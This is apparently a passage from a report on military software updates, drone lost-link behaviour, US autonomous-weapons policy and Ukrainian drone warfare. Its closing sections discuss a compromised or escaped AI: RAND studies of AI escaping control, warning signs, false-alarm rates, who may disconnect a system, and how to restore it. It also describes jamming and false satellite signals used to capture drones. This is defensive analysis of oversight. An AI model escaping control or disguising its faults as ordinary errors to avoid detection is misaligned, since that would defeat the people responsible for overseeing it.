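| Day on which a bad change first shows itself | Vehicles that have received it |
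|---|---|
| 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 110 |
| 15 | 1,000 |

Careless mistakes such as CrowdStrike's usually show up early. An attacker who knows the rollout schedule can wait until it ends, and the SolarWinds back door stayed dormant for about as long as this whole rollout takes. Testers can set the clock forward on a spare vehicle to trigger a change timed for a later date, but they cannot try every place, target or radio signal that might trigger one.

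The schedule is a disadvantage if the update repairs a known flaw, because all but 10 vehicles stay exposed for the first week and 890 stay exposed for two weeks. Between 890 and 990 vehicles are at stake either way, so the decision depends mostly on whether a bad update whose faults appear early is more likely than an attack through the flaw before the rollout ends.

### Unrepaired flaws and old threat data

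AI has made it riskier to delay repairs. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over 300 a day. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers are also getting faster. In the British test of a simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra usually took over the research department in less than a day, so two weeks would be a long time to leave a similar network unrepaired.

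These numbers overstate the danger to an isolated weapon. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities, and many of the rest are in office and web software that a vehicle does not contain. An attacker also needs a way to reach the flaw, so a vehicle with no outside connection is safer than a connected one with the same flaw, although agent.btz and Stuxnet show that it is not completely safe. The 1.4 percent figure may still understate the risk to a weapon, because a hostile state will work much harder to disable a missile battery than a criminal would to exploit a typical flaw.

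An army can shorten the schedule in an emergency. If it updated the three groups on days 0, 1 and 2, the last 890 vehicles would be exposed to the flaw for two days, and an update that failed immediately would still show up in the first group. Crews could meanwhile turn off the faulty function or the radio through which it can be reached. But an intruder who controlled the update channel could invent an emergency to rush the army. A commander should therefore have evidence of the flaw from someone other than the supplier before shortening the schedule.

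Verified software would make long delays between updates safer, because it should need fewer urgent repairs. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proving that software is secure instead of rushing to patch it. Although Galois sells verification, the HACMS results support its argument for a small core that rarely changes, but not for a command system with dozens of applications from different companies.

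Old threat data is a harder problem, because an enemy can make the data out of date by changing a radar or a jammer, however good the software is. The US Navy's rapid loop in the Red Sea produced a change about every eight days. If each change had taken two weeks to roll out, the next would often have been ready before the last one reached every ship. An armed force can send threat data faster than code if a strict parser checks the format and specialists compare the entries with an independent source. These checks would catch a malformed file and some false entries, but not an error that both sources shared.

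How long a system can wait for a software update depends on how much it communicates with the outside and how quickly its task changes. Nuclear missiles, engine controllers and the circuits that release weapons can usually wait months for a thoroughly tested update. Ordinary ground vehicles can probably tolerate the two-week schedule. A command network with thousands of users and many commercial programs needs urgent security fixes within days, and electronic warfare equipment may need new data within hours.

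Many weapons contain both kinds of software. A fighter's flight controls hardly need to change during a war, while its threat library may be out of date in a week. The US Air Force wants to separate flight-safety software from mission software, which would also let it keep the flight-control software fixed while updating the rest. Compartments like those in the HACMS helicopter could keep a bad mission update from affecting the controls.

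## Keeping human authority when the link is cut

Even with well-separated software, a pilotless drone needs a link to receive orders. An intruder could use that link to command the drone, and its operator would use the same link to stop it. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* correctly argues that a weapon connected to a network already contains the means to defeat it remotely, but disconnecting the weapon also leaves its operator unable to call off an attack.

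Designers can ease this conflict but not remove it. A drone could have a separate radio channel, with its own key, that accepts only stop orders. An intruder who seized that channel could ground the drone but not aim it.

Another method is a permission that expires. An officer authorises an attack in a certain area for a certain time, and the weapon makes itself safe when the time runs out unless it receives a new authorisation. A drone flying at 100 km/h with ten minutes' permission could travel about 17 kilometres after its last contact. With two minutes' permission it could travel only about 3 kilometres, but an enemy could disarm it by jamming it for two minutes.

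### What a drone does without its operator

Each kind of lost-link behaviour leaves people with something different.

| Behaviour | What people keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone, its weapons and its records | It needs reliable navigation |
| Land at once | Certainty that the flight is over | The enemy may reach the drone first |
| Loiter | Time to restore the link | Fuel runs out, and the drone is an easy target |
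| Hold fire but keep flying | The decision to use force | The enemy can protect a target by jamming |
| Continue the mission | Only the decision made before the link failed | Nobody can call off the attack |

Returning to base can fail, even though it seems the safest response to a lost link. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact during a test in Maryland and flew into restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault that kept the helicopter from following its lost-link procedure. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 spy drone. An Iranian engineer said his colleagues had jammed its link and then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction. Nobody has settled which account is right, but the Iranian one describes a real weakness in any drone that navigates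 home by satellite.

In 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan and sent a fighter to shoot it down before it crossed the border. This method was crude, but it did not depend on the Reaper's own software.

An enemy who knows a drone's lost-link behaviour can also exploit it. If every drone in a fleet flies home when its link fails, the enemy can send the whole fleet home by jamming the links. A harmful update could also change the behaviour, so the code that controls it belongs in the small, verified part of the software that rarely changes.

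### The American rule on lost links

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected an Army colonel who had made that claim in 2021, but *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) still said that the directive mandates human involvement in every engagement.

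The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, meaning weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. If communications failed or degraded, such a weapon could still finish an attack on a target that an authorised operator had already selected, but it could not select and attack a new one.

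The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version and leaves the rule out. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon limits the effect of this omission, because it still covers only weapons that attack targets an operator has selected. A drone that began choosing its own targets when its link failed would have an autonomous mode. A system with such a mode needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before it enters service, unless it is one of some exempt defensive and non-lethal weapons. The deputy secretary can waive this review in an urgent case.

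The 2023 version also requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator, so if the link is dead, it must end the attack. But an approved autonomous weapon may continue without contact while it is within those limits. It relies on its clock and navigation to stay within them, and false satellite signals can corrupt both.

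Some autonomous weapons defend a base or vehicle against sudden attack while an operator supervises. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) explains that the old directive exempted these weapons from senior review only if people were on site, where they could shut a faulty one down by hand. In a less noticed change, the new version also exempts weapons that a distant operator supervises over a network. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, describes this as an expansion of what the policy permits. If the network fails, the operator can no longer intervene, and the directive has no specific rule for that case.

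The 2023 version may not last much longer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force, unless the Pentagon has replaced it without making the new one public. Shanahan, the retired general, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly that quickly.

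Senator Ruben Gallego also questioned the deadline. If an autonomous weapon caused an incident abroad, the host country might restrict American bases or overflights. Gallego (2026) argued that this gives adversaries a reason to cause such incidents by manipulating systems that the Pentagon has rushed into use.

Congress may restore some of what the 2023 version dropped. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to intervene in or end an attack, and that systems have fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control. It would also create a record of failures and near misses. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

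Other governments have accepted a more general commitment in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls on them to be able to respond when a military AI system behaves in unintended ways, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. The 2023 directive has almost the same wording among its principles for AI. The Declaration is not binding, and it does not explain how to deactivate a weapon that has lost its link, so a state could meet it with a stop button that works only while the weapon is connected. The directive's limits on time and area fill part of this gap, because they make a weapon stop by itself when its operators cannot stop it.

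### Two answers from Ukraine

Jamming has made lost links an everyday problem in Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, though jamming was only one of the causes. Both armies have looked for drones that can withstand jamming and have found two very different kinds.

One kind of drone unrolls a thin optical fibre behind it as it flies. Russia began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The fibre carries the pilot's commands out and the video back, so radio jamming has no effect, and an intruder would have to reach the cable or the pilot's equipment. The pilot can break off the attack until the last moment. SpaceX's speed limits would not affect such a drone either. But the spool is heavy and leaves less room for explosives, the fibre can snag or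 break, and most early models could fly only 10 to 20 kilometres.

The other kind finishes the attack by itself. The pilot marks a target, and software on the drone follows it for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is usually worst. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs fewer than two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. The estimate rests partly on interviews with people who make the drones, but an army would find even half that improvement hard to turn down.

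By Bondar's count, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, roughly 0.5 percent of the drones it acquired. The number then grew quickly. In July 2025, Auterion said it would supply 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

A pilot who uses on-board targeting still chooses the target but can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view after the link drops. American policy would treat both these drones and those controlled through a fibre-optic cable leniently. The US directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, and this exemption probably covers fibre-optic drones. The directive classes a drone that homes in on a target chosen by its operator as semi-autonomous, so it would not need senior review.

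On-board targeting also makes remote updates more dangerous. A drone that can follow a tank by itself already has much of what it needs to pick one out. An update could add the rest, and the pilot might not learn of the change until the link failed.

A fibre-optic link comes closer to resolving the conflict between keeping the operator connected and keeping intruders out, but it works only over short distances. Designers of drones that fly hundreds of kilometres still have to choose between a radio link and more autonomy.

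### Fighting without the network

People also need a plan for losing their links. Armies have long prepared for this by having commanders state their intent in advance. A good order explains the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants, so a captain who is cut off can change the method and still serve the purpose. This works for hours or perhaps days, until the situation has changed too much for the order to apply.

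Navies practise radio silence, in which ships receive broadcasts but do not transmit, so that the enemy cannot locate them. Crews who do this regularly know how to work with little contact, which would help them if they had to stop trusting their network.

American units also list four ways to communicate, known as PACE: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A unit might use a satellite data link first, then a long-range radio, then a telephone line, then a messenger. The list is only useful if the four do not share a weakness, so two chat programs that run on the same server count as one. Nuclear forces use several kinds of network for the same reason.

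A paper plot is a map on which staff mark positions by hand from voice reports. It is slow and holds far less information than Maven or the Army's new network, but someone who breaks into the network can't edit it. A headquarters that keeps one throughout a battle can compare it with the screen and may notice if a platoon is missing from the screen. The soldiers' whiteboard maps in the Mojave Desert provided this check by accident.

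Celestial navigation does something similar for a ship's position. With a sextant and a clear sky, a trained navigator can usually fix the position to within a mile or two. That is too imprecise for aiming a missile but good enough to detect false satellite signals that have drawn a ship far off course. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary, but resumed in 2015.

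Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues more broadly for such skills because one hacked program can affect every machine that runs it, while a soldier who changes sides can do only local damage, as when individual Afghan soldiers attacked American troops. It recommends retiring older stand-alone equipment more slowly and training people to navigate, communicate and fight without computers. It also argues that skilled operators are more likely to notice when a machine begins to fail, which Iran's engineers at Natanz did not do.

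Armed forces publish few measurements of how well they fight without their networks. The best-known result comes from Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American war game. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who played the enemy, used motorcycle messengers and light signals instead of electronic communications. His simulated attack sank 16 American warships. Participants later blamed part of the result on flaws in the simulation. Van Riper had also planned his surprise attack in advance, and attacks of that kind are the easiest to run by messenger. The game is therefore weak evidence of how a force built around networks would cope if it lost them in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon has disconnected F-35 squadrons' servers in tests that might help to answer that, but it has not published the results.

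### When the AI itself is suspect

Jamming is obvious, and crews respond by trying to restore the link. If they suspect the AI, they have to cut a link that seems to be working well and then decide when to trust it again.

In a 2025 study for RAND, an American research institute, Elika Somani and colleagues looked at how governments could prepare for an AI system that escapes human control. They divide the response into detecting the problem, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it, and they argue for planning all three in advance. In another RAND study that year, Michael Vermeer examined last resorts against an AI that had already spread around the world: shutting down the internet, setting off electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing another AI to hunt it. He found them all doubtful or very harmful. An armed force knows where its own network's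 cables are, so it is in a much better position while the AI is still on that network.

Fewer people should have the authority to disconnect a system when doing so would have a larger effect. Any soldier could be allowed to switch off a single tablet, and a brigade commander could be allowed to remove an AI application from the brigade's network. Shutting down a system like Maven everywhere should require two senior officers, as a missile launch does. They would have to send the order by a route that keeps the suspect AI from reading or altering it.

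The supplier may notice a problem first because it sees how the same model behaves for other customers. But the White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a reasonable response to the dispute over Claude, but it means a supplier with an urgent warning must be able, at any hour, to reach an official with the authority to act.

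An AI gives grounds for suspicion when it acts outside its task, when its activity logs stop, or when its screen doesn't match the paper plot. People may still overlook these signs because they check a system less once it has proved useful. Annett and Giordano warn that operators may also learn the results of their actions only through the same system. For example, a staff that checks a strike only on Maven's screen cannot discover that Maven is wrong about the result.

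False alarms are the opposite problem. Suppose a headquarters has a compromised AI on one day in 1,000, and a warning sign appears on 90 percent of those days but also on 1 percent of normal days. Only about 8 percent of the warnings would be real. If staff waited for a second, independent and equally reliable sign, about 89 percent of the double warnings would be real, but staff would catch 81 percent of compromises instead of 90. A sensible rule would be to double-check targets after one sign and disconnect after two. An attacker who could imitate ordinary errors would produce fewer warning signs.

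Once staff distrust the network, they also have to doubt any order that came through it. A familiar voice on the radio is no longer good evidence that an order is genuine, because AI can imitate voices. Armies have an older way to authenticate orders, in which one person reads out a challenge from a printed table and the other gives the matching reply. It still works if nobody has stored the table on a computer and units change tables often. But a correct reply proves only that the speaker has the table, so officers should confirm the most serious orders by a second route.

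To readmit the system, technicians first need to copy the logs and memory, because wiping the machines would destroy the evidence of what happened. They can then reinstall the software from a copy kept offline, replace every password and key the AI could have reached, and check the fingerprint of the model's weights. The Pentagon's long struggle with agent.btz shows that a single overlooked drive can undo this work.

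A clean copy helps if an intruder altered the AI after delivery. If the fault came from training, the clean copy has it too, and an older version from the same company might also have it. The force would then have to use a different model or do without one. Whichever model it uses, the system could restart without the power to send orders while staff compare its output with their own for several days. Someone other than the officer who most wants the system back should approve each further step in restoring its powers.

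The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" as covering preparation, detection and recovery, including recovery from attacks, but its public text never uses the term in an instruction. The classified annex or the joint security strategy the memorandum ordered may address this, but no public American document seems to settle who may disconnect a military AI or who may reconnect it.

### Whether disconnecting loses the battle

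Many officers would object that a force that switches off its best tools during a battle will lose to one that keeps them on. The objection is serious, because the small teams that use Maven would find only a fraction of their targets without it. An enemy who could not break into the system might still plant enough false signs of a break-in to make its users turn it off.

Whether to disconnect depends on how the two possible losses compare. If fighting on with a compromised AI would do ten times as much damage as fighting without AI, a commander should disconnect once the chance of compromise is above 10 percent. In the example above, one warning sign falls just short of that threshold and two clearly exceed it. If training halved the damage from fighting without AI, the threshold would fall to 5 percent, and a single sign would justify disconnecting. A force that has never rehearsed will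 find disconnection so damaging that it keeps using a system it has good reason to distrust.

A commander can also disconnect part of a system. Staff could remove the AI that proposes targets and keep the radios and the map, or keep the AI for supply planning and stop using it for strikes. This gives up less capability than going back to paper, provided that engineers have built the system's parts to work separately.

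The objection is strongest in missile defence, where people have only seconds to react and no manual method is fast enough. Even the Dakota Digital Academy's article accepts that armed forces must risk automation where speed is critical. The best protection in such cases is a simple, local defensive system with pinned software and a crew close enough to shut it off.

Responsible Statecraft doubts that the armed services would pay for both digital weapons and a second fleet of older ones. Training people to work without the new systems costs much less than a second fleet, but it takes time away from learning those systems, and skills fade without practice. The Senate's draft bill would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills its people need in combat. It would be more useful to switch the AI off without warning during a large exercise and publish how much slower the staff became.
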